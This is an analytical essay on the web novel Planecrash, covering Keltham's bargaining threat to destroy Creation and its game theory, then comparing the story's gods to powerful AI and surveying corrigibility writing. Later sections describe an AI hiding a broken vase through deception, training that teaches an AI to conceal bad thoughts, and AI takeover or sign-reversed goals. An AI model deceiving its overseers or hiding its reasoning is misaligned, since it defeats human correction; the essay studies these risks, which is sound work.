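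With his Wisdom raised, Keltham has found a way to suffer less without changing what he wants. He thinks about destroying Creation in a form that doesn't set off his emotions, and he means to return to the ordinary form before his final decision so that they can affect him as they always would have. He doesn't repair the rest of his personality because he worries that doing so would change what he wants. He could work out what sort of person he might have grown into and imitate him, but that person might be too different from the Keltham who first decided to destroy Creation.

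Keltham can't rely on a rescue either. He and Carissa suspect that friendly powers are working on something better, but he pretends they don't exist, and takes full moral responsibility for destroying the world whether or not someone stops him. Deciding as though the gods will refuse helps here too. If he asked for less because of a hint that Pharasma might say no, that would show he had been choosing his demands for their effect on her. He thinks she would refuse a demand chosen that way anyway.

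### Threats made through other people

A god who wanted concessions could try to get around the rule by helping someone sincere. Nethys has a motive to do this. According to the reader's summary, he has seen several versions of these events and prefers the world that Keltham negotiates to the present one. But he prefers the present one to no world, so he ranks the outcomes in the same order as the bluffer. If Keltham succeeded only because Nethys helped him, the other gods would treat the demand as a threat from Nethys and ignore it.

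Nethys therefore intervenes only in ways that all the major gods will approve of afterwards. He limits collateral damage and nudges Keltham to be friendlier in the final talks. He removes an obstacle only after Keltham has proved that he could overcome it alone, so Nethys's help can save time and lives but can't give Keltham the power that backs his demand.

Carissa is in a similar position. She wants Hell gone but dreads the end of the world, so she has to be careful about her reasons for helping. She also worries about who chose where Keltham would land. Arriving among the Chelish, who deceived him, made him readier to destroy the world. If a god who only wanted reforms put him there for that reason, that would be a "threat-by-proxy". She used to suspect Nethys and his allies, but now thinks they would have chosen somewhere less likely to push him towards destruction, and she wants to find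 out who did choose it. She assumes that Keltham would carry on even if he learned that he was someone's threat and that Pharasma was going to ignore him.

Keltham's own theory is that the sender was a distant and far more powerful being. He thinks many such beings would lose much more from what they like least than they could gain from what they like best. The −100 and +1 he uses for human values would also fit a being that cared only about shapes, loving one kind of spiral and hating another. Beings like this could all benefit from a pact against anyone who deliberately produces what others hate most. A member that didn't care about torture would still protect strangers from it, because other members would in return prevent the spirals it hates.

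The pact is worth joining for the spiral-hater even if it works badly. Suppose the spiral-hater thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that its partner exists, and that the partner will return only a tenth of what it should. Each unit of effort then brings back 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 units of protection. The spiral-hater still breaks even, because a bad spiral is 100 times as bad as a good one is good. A being with the opposite values, at +100 for a good spiral and −1 for a bad one, would need 100 units of protection for each unit of effort, so it has little reason to join.

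On this theory, a member of the coalition made a trade with the makers of Pharasma's wider universe to get Keltham in. It chose a teenager because they would have wanted more in return for a more effective agent. This answers Carissa's worry only if that member would rather see Creation destroyed than left as it is. If it wanted reform but preferred the present world to none, it would be threatening Pharasma through Keltham, just as Nethys would. Keltham admits that the theory isn't good, and says he uses it mainly to organise his evidence. Carissa agrees that it isn't good, and thinks Nethys and Cayden Cailean explain most of the strangeness. She also finds it bleak to imagine a reality full of beings for whom avoiding the worst matters so much more than anything good.

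### How much can he demand?

Carissa wants Keltham to work out the least he could accept and to make sure that Pharasma can grant it. She suggests asking Pharasma to appoint her as the lawful ruler of Hell. Pharasma already decides who has authority over the afterlives, so this would be easier for her than remaking the world. Keltham doesn't want to name his minimum, because the gods would then offer exactly that. He says that anyone willing to accept a tiny share of the gains will never get a better offer, however high the stakes.

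He has in mind the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Dath ilan's solution is to sometimes reject unfair offers. Suppose there are 10 coins, a fair share is 5, and the proposer offers 4. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 6*p* coins, which is less than the 5 from a fair offer whenever *p* is below 5/6. The responder should therefore accept with a probability just under 5/6. The offer of 4 is then worth only about 3.3 coins to the responder on average, but the proposer does better by offering 5. For an offer of 0.01 coins, the threshold is just over one half.

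Carissa is horrified that Keltham might play this game with the world. Judging by the table, he would need to refuse much less often than the responder with the coins, because the gods have so much more to lose. Suppose the fair deal is the one worth 5 to them, and they instead offer a stingier reform worth 8. Compared with destruction, these deals are worth 1,005 and 1,008. Keltham can ensure that they gain nothing from the stingier offer by accepting it with a probability just under 1,005/1,008. He would then have about a 0.3 per cent chance of refusing, and so of killing everyone, over the terms of a deal that might already have closed Hell.

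It is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a threat. If Keltham scores the stingier reform at 20 and destruction at 0, then destroying the world is worse for him than accepting, and he would do it only to give the gods a reason to offer more. Some readers complain more generally that Yudkowsky's approach tells people to ignore threats but also to punish exploitation, and one side's deterrent can look like a threat to the other. They want a mathematical rule that separates deterrents from threats, and they don't find one in the story.

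A deterrent can't differ from a threat by serving a good cause, because the theory is supposed to work for agents with any values. Another reader suggests that threats are wrong only between agents with compatible values. The table counts against this, because the bluffer agrees with the gods about destruction and Keltham does not, yet the gods ignore the bluffer and not Keltham.

A better answer is that people use deterrents to stop others from taking more than a fair share, and threats to get more than a fair share themselves. The rule for unfair offers fits this distinction, but applying it requires knowing what a fair share is. A merchant who gives every highwayman half of his remaining silk has only a thirty-second of the original amount left after five of them, although each split was even. He would do better to refuse and let a robber burn the silk. A highwayman who could keep other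 robbers away for the next twenty miles would at least be offering him a service in return.

The fair share also depends on what would happen without a deal. Suppose two people can earn 10 by working together and nothing apart, so an even split gives them 5 each. Now suppose one of them can burn down the other's house, which would leave him 1 worse off and the other 8 worse off. If they count the fire as the outcome without a deal, they start from −1 and −8, and cooperation gains them 19 in total. Splitting that gain evenly leaves the one who can set the fire with 8.5 and the other with 1.5.

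An attempt to predict the ending of Planecrash inspired the ROSE value, a bargaining rule designed to resist threats like the arsonist's. It is an alternative to the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing gains that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. The Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies a particular set of assumptions, but coherent agents can reject some of those assumptions and so disagree about what is fair. Keltham and the gods also have no common scale for measuring an even split, since doubling all the scores one side gives to outcomes wouldn't change its choices.

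### The settlement

According to the reader's summary, Keltham becomes a minor god, builds weapons that can destroy the world and announces that destroying it is his BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The other gods agree to shut down Hell, stop holding back mortal technology and make a few other changes that require little of them and improve life for mortals.

This is more than the minimum Carissa argued for, and she did not think the part about technology was worth risking the world for. But most of it only requires the gods to stop doing things, and Keltham had already suspected that might be enough to let mortals improve the world themselves.

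Keltham then puts himself into long-term stasis to see whether the world will feel less alien in the future. According to TV Tropes, Carissa and Pilar also ascend through the Starstone. Before her ascent, Carissa hoped to rule a Hell where everyone would become the greatest thing they could be. She thought it could be right to hurt the dead if this made them stronger, but promised not to because people she wanted to cooperate with would object.

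### Does sincerity make the demand any better?

The gods' test shows whether someone would really destroy the world, not whether they should. Rovagug would pass it easily. A person who loved the world and would never harm it would have nothing to bargain with, however badly the gods treated them.

Carissa objects to this whole way of thinking. She doesn't think it unfair that the gods who imprisoned Rovagug have more influence than people who came later and did not help. To her, asking for something in return for saving the world is quite different from demanding it in return for not destroying the world. She would have helped against Rovagug without conditions and can work with those who set conditions on their help, but she thinks everyone else needs protection from people who make demands like Keltham's.

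Keltham replies that the gods chose to listen only to those who could destroy Creation, so they can't complain when a mortal qualifies. But this answers only the gods, since the people of Creation didn't choose that rule. Carissa says he represents those people poorly because most of them want very much to go on existing, and she thinks gods such as Sarenrae are closer to their values than he is. Keltham doesn't really believe her, but he says that, apart from his lingering attachment to her, her claim to speak for the people of Creation is almost the only reason he is considering asking for less.

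## How far do the gods resemble powerful AI systems?

Keltham thinks somebody may have built Pharasma. He suggests this to Carissa in *the meeting of their minds*, while they argue about why the afterlives look like something a human might design yet send children to Hell. He speaks of an "Entity" rather than an AI, but AI safety researchers have long worried about people trying to give a powerful mind good values and getting them slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky has written about this under his own name.

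### Who made Pharasma?

Carissa has already remarked that Pharasma's rules look human. Under them, people go to an afterlife that reflects how they behaved, and most people in Golarion think the wicked should suffer. She guesses that the system overlaps with human values by about 90 per cent, which she would not expect if a distant alien had designed it.

Keltham's explanation begins in an earlier universe, where people tried to build a being that shared their ideas of good and evil. He supposes that selling souls was nearly always wicked there, and that the authorities sent offenders to prison. From examples or some kind of training, the being learned that evildoers should be punished, that written rules define who they are, and that punishment means sending them somewhere they don't like, but not what any of this was for. When it had a universe of its own, it copied the outward form of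 these practices. Soul trading became Evil everywhere, whatever the trader intended, and Hell replaced prison. In one legend, Pharasma is the last survivor of a previous universe. Keltham suspects that she ate that universe because it was not what she wanted.

On this theory, soul trading was a measurable proxy for wickedness. It worked well while nobody was trying to get acts classed as Evil, but Asmodeus has every reason to try. Carissa makes the same point less formally, saying that even if Pharasma agreed with humans about 99 per cent of Good and Evil, Asmodeus could still leave the world much less than 99 per cent as good.

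Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of act and Pharasma misjudges ten of them. If people's acts are spread evenly over the kinds, she is wrong about one act in a hundred. But if a government arranges daily life so that half of people's acts are of those ten kinds, she is wrong about half, although her rules have not changed. Cheliax's soul-backed currency has this effect.

Keltham thinks a mind like Pharasma's must have foreseen this. Because she left the rule alone and also permits Malediction, he concludes that she never cared about the wickedness behind the rule and values the distorted copy for its own sake.

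Keltham wishes Pharasma had been entirely inhuman. An alien god might have used its power to make strange shapes, whereas Pharasma is just human enough to care about hurting people. He concludes that nobody should give humanlike values to a being of godlike power without being certain of getting them exactly right. If he had to build a god to help Golarion, he would build it for one narrow problem and avoid any task that meant copying his own values into it. He blames Pharasma's makers, rather than Pharasma herself, for what she is, because they knew some mathematics and should have asked what would happen if something went slightly wrong.

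Keltham is open to evidence that the alternatives to Pharasma are worse. He has considered releasing a creature from outside Creation, sealed beneath a forest in Cheliax, and trying to talk to it by tapping out prime numbers. People who have met such creatures report horror. If he felt that horror too at his present intelligence, he might decide that Pharasma was comparatively nice and worth keeping. Carissa already thinks so, and expects the attempt would get him squashed.

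### How common are near misses?

If a nearly right god is worse than an alien one, anyone thinking of building a god needs to know how often attempts end in a near miss. Suppose, for illustration, that exact success scores 50, an alien god that leaves nobody alive scores 0, and a near miss scores −100. An attempt with probability *p* of success and *m* of a near miss is then worth 50*p* − 100*m*, which is better than an empty universe only if success is more than twice as likely as a near miss. People who already live well would want better odds, since an alien god would end their good lives.

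Keltham expects near misses to be rare where there is no magic. A wizard in Golarion can cast Fox's Cunning to make someone cleverer without knowing how the spell works, because the magic hides the complexity behind a simple word like "Intelligence". If Pharasma's makers used such spells to choose her values, a small flaw in a spell would have changed the meaning only slightly. Keltham compares her to a badly worded contract with Asmodeus, which still delivers something that looks like what the customer asked for.

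A faulty computer program goes wrong in stranger ways than, in Keltham's example, cooking a good tomato stew instead of a carrot stew. In a world like dath ilan, people would have to build a mind from the physics up, and a small error in the specification could produce something very far from what they meant. The resulting god might see no difference between living people and tiny dolls shaped like people, and would make the dolls because they take fewer resources to make. That universe would have no people, and therefore no Hell.

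Carissa doubts that it takes magic to produce a god whose values are almost human. People might try hard to teach a god human values, but not quite hard enough. Others might turn themselves into gods by a process that resolves their own confusions slightly wrongly. If human values are hard to define, there could be many nearly right versions for every right one. She is tempted to work out, purely on paper, how to build a god without magic, to see what kinds of god the attempts would produce.

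Keltham answers with an analogy to Prestidigitation, a minor spell. Few diagrams produce it correctly, more produce it with serious faults, and vastly more don't produce it at all. Wizards can still cast it because they don't draw diagrams at random. Likewise, anyone who gets a god even roughly right on the first attempt probably has systematic methods for aiming and correcting errors, so the outcome depends on how precise those methods are.

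He measures precision in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. If there are 2^40 possible designs, of which 2^10 are roughly right and one of those is exactly right, then ruling out the complete failures takes 30 bits and finding the right design takes only ten more. Makers who can do the first may well be able to do the second. But makers whose methods supply 35 bits, like the people in Carissa's case who try hard but not quite hard enough, are left with 32 designs, 31 of which are near misses.

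Keltham admits that he has never seen the real figures. He infers from the ideas that dath ilan keeps out of public discussion that it is secretly working on the problem. He reasons that the problem can't look hopeless if dath ilan is working on it, or easy if dath ilan would rather let the planet run for a few decades than attempt a solution at once.

### Yudkowsky on fates worse than death

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) warns about a related danger he calls hyperexistential risk, which is an AI whose results would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks few goals would produce such results, because most simple goals would lead a powerful AI merely to kill people. To produce something worse than death, it would have to identify what people most want to avoid. He therefore advises developers to keep well away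 from any design that contains this information.

If developers gave an AI an exact account of human values, *V*, a single sign error would make it minimize *V*, and it would know everything it needed to do so. In the story, this happened to Zon-Kuthon. An extortionist could also use *V* to find the most effective threat.

Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, *W*, under which the worst possible event is for a particular meaningless number to appear on a piece of paper. If *V* runs from −100 to 50 and each such paper lowers utility by 1,000, an AI with the sign of its utility function reversed would gain at most 100 from human misery but 1,000 from every sheet, so it would make the papers instead. He doesn't think the decoy would last, because an AI with the intended sign would notice that the only reason anyone would write the number is that the AI minds it, and would leave *W* out of any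 successor it built.

He prefers not to give an early AI a full description of human values. If it learns from labelled examples, the people labelling them could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the AI's goals would then not make it pursue torture in particular.

Keltham fears a distorted copy of human values, whereas Yudkowsky fears that even an exact copy could end up reversed or exposed to blackmail. Both favour a limited task for the same reason, and both expect ordinary failures to be alien. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that AIs made by current methods would be too alien to be safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises this argument, which is central to the book, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*.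 He hopes people can control AIs' motivations and options well enough to use their work in making the next generation safer, which is a lower standard than Keltham's exact copy.

Max Harms, another colleague of Yudkowsky's, is closer to Keltham. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin says that most people in AI are trying to give their systems good values. Harms wants an AI that has no views about how the world should be, defers to its operators, lets them modify it and is indifferent to shutdown. Wiblin says no AI company is working on this. Keltham worries that the copy would be wrong from the start, while Harms thinks that even values people agree with would become distorted as the AI improved itself, and would lead to a violent takeover. The story's coherent gods would resist this distortion, but Carissa's confused people who turn themselves into gods might not.

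### Serving a god who can hardly speak

Harms's ideal is an extreme form of corrigibility, the property of an agent that accepts correction and does not work against those directing it. In *Planecrash*, the characters who think hardest about this property are humans serving a god. In a long essay published at the end of 2024, a reviewer calls their position "a weird inverse version of the AI alignment problem". Alignment researchers want to know how people could steer a mind much cleverer than their own, whereas the god's servants in Cheliax have to work out how to let a cleverer mind steer them when it can convey very little.

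Asmodeus's orders about Keltham show the difficulty. An anonymous review in the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* (2025) recounts that Abadar bargained with Asmodeus to protect Keltham. Cheliax had to let Keltham leave if he wished, and could not torture him or control his mind while he stayed. Asmodeus passed these terms on to his priests, who resorted to deception. Later a devil brought mysterious instructions implying that Asmodeus had chosen Carissa for some great purpose, and her superiors had to decide how to respond.

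Aspexia Rugatonn, the head of the Asmodean church in Cheliax, understands this kind of service best. According to the 2024 reviewer, she spends much of her time annoyed that other people don't know how to be useful within the limits of Asmodeus's instructions. She becomes emotional only once, when someone from Cheliax finally explains corrigibility as well as she could. A servant who follows instructions too rigidly is no help once circumstances change, and one who guesses freely at what Asmodeus wants may end up doing something he doesn't want. Aspexia's skill also shows that a corrigible agent is only as good as whoever directs it, since Asmodeus wants tyranny and slavery.

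Cheliax is less successful at controlling thoughts. Its mind-reading discourages clear thought, which one reader considers a major weakness of the country. Another says the story helped readers see why training an AI to have pleasant, readable thoughts works against interpretability, the effort to understand what is going on inside it. If developers penalised every bad thought they could see, the AI might learn to hide them.

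One reader who spent much of 2025 on the story goes much further, and thinks a large part of it is a metaphor for creating AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023) describes it more cautiously as "a story about a lot of things, but also about alignment". The review in the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* treats it as a role-playing game, a remake of *The Truman Show*, a mathematics textbook and a love story, and none of these readings depends on AI.

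### The list of principles

One passage is explicitly about AI. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that he was drafting a list of principles for AGI corrigibility as part of the novel, and challenged others to write a better one before he posted his. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the finished list. In the novel, the list belongs to the Basement of the World, a dath ilani project that works out in advance how to build a limited AI, which it calls a Thing, in case it ever has to build one quickly.

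The Thing gets a task with limits on time, space, knowledge and effort, much like Keltham's narrow god. The list's example is an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron. The broom may flood the workshop unless its makers specify how long the cauldron must stay full, and that a 99.9 per cent chance of its being full is as good as 99.99 per cent. The Thing should also stop searching once it has an adequate solution, because the best solution to one problem tends to push other things to extremes. Telling it to have as little effect as possible is no substitute for these limits, because it might then cure a patient's cancer and make sure the patient died anyway, so that the cure changed nothing else.

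An off-switch on the broom doesn't stop other brooms it has enchanted, so everything the Thing builds or plans needs an off-switch too. The Thing should avoid modelling other minds, in case it imagines hostile aliens who will punish it unless it does what they want. It should also never contain its makers' true utility function, even if they could write it down, because of the same dangers of reversal and blackmail that Yudkowsky described five years earlier. Keltham's warning about Pharasma is therefore close to Yudkowsky's own advice.

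In reply to Yudkowsky's challenge, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that a list of principles was probably the wrong way to approach the problem, and that he would rather ask what leads a system to be corrigible. He imagines an AI that breaks a vase while cleaning someone's house. It could report the accident, tidy up without mentioning it, make a feeble attempt to hide it, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out. The owner might rate these 8, 5, 2 and 10 out of 10, the last only because the deception worked. Honest behaviour and successful deception both score well, while the behaviour between them scores badly.

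Christiano thinks this gap makes corrigibility a natural category, which a system could learn without a rule for every case. Some researchers hope the gap would also keep a system from becoming deceptive during training, but he doesn't think they can rely on that. Another commenter asked how a small dip in the ratings could stop an AI that had a great deal to gain by getting past it.

The last item on the list is the possibility that a Thing could understand corrigibility well enough to invent the safeguards its makers forgot. This is close to what Christiano wants. Dath ilan considers it too deep and too hard to pin down for a hurried project. If it worked, near misses would be much less dangerous, because an agent that was slightly wrong about its overseer's wishes could still know that the overseer would want the error corrected, and help correct it. Pharasma has no wish to help correct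 her makers' mistakes, so they became permanent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The 2024 reviewer admires the story's ideas but warns against treating their success in Golarion as evidence about the real world. In a reply to a reader, the reviewer says the gods' situation is finely tuned to make corrigibility and functional decision theory important. Under functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses the decision procedure that leads to the best results, not just the best single act. Writers can hardly avoid building worlds that work as they think the real one does, so an argument that holds in the story may not hold in reality.

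The gods' bargains depend on stable values and, among the Lawful gods, on inspecting something like source code. Present AI systems get their dispositions from training, and their developers can't reliably predict what goals a system will pursue in a new situation. Reading the code doesn't solve this, because most of what the system has learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. One AI system can't yet give another the sort of proof that Abadar could give Iomedae.

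Communicating with a god also differs from communicating with an AI system. Asmodeus's servants can usually trust that an order reflects what he wants, but they get so few orders that they have to guess at the rest. People can question an AI system for as long as they like, but it is hard to know whether its answers describe what it will do. Aspexia's skill at interpreting a few words from a god whose aims she knows wouldn't help them much. Pharasma's makers, if they existed, resemble AI developers more closely than Asmodeus's servants do, because they had to choose a mind's values before they could see what it would do with them.

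Returning to the essay later, the reviewer called *Planecrash* the most explicit statement of Yudkowsky's philosophy and still found that philosophy often illuminating. But the reviewer considered it "not yet a scientific theory" and more like macroeconomics than physics, because it sometimes gives coherent predictions but can't trace events step by step. The reviewer also thought that many people in AI safety who believe they have moved away from Yudkowsky's views keep some of the certainty without the system of ideas that supported it.
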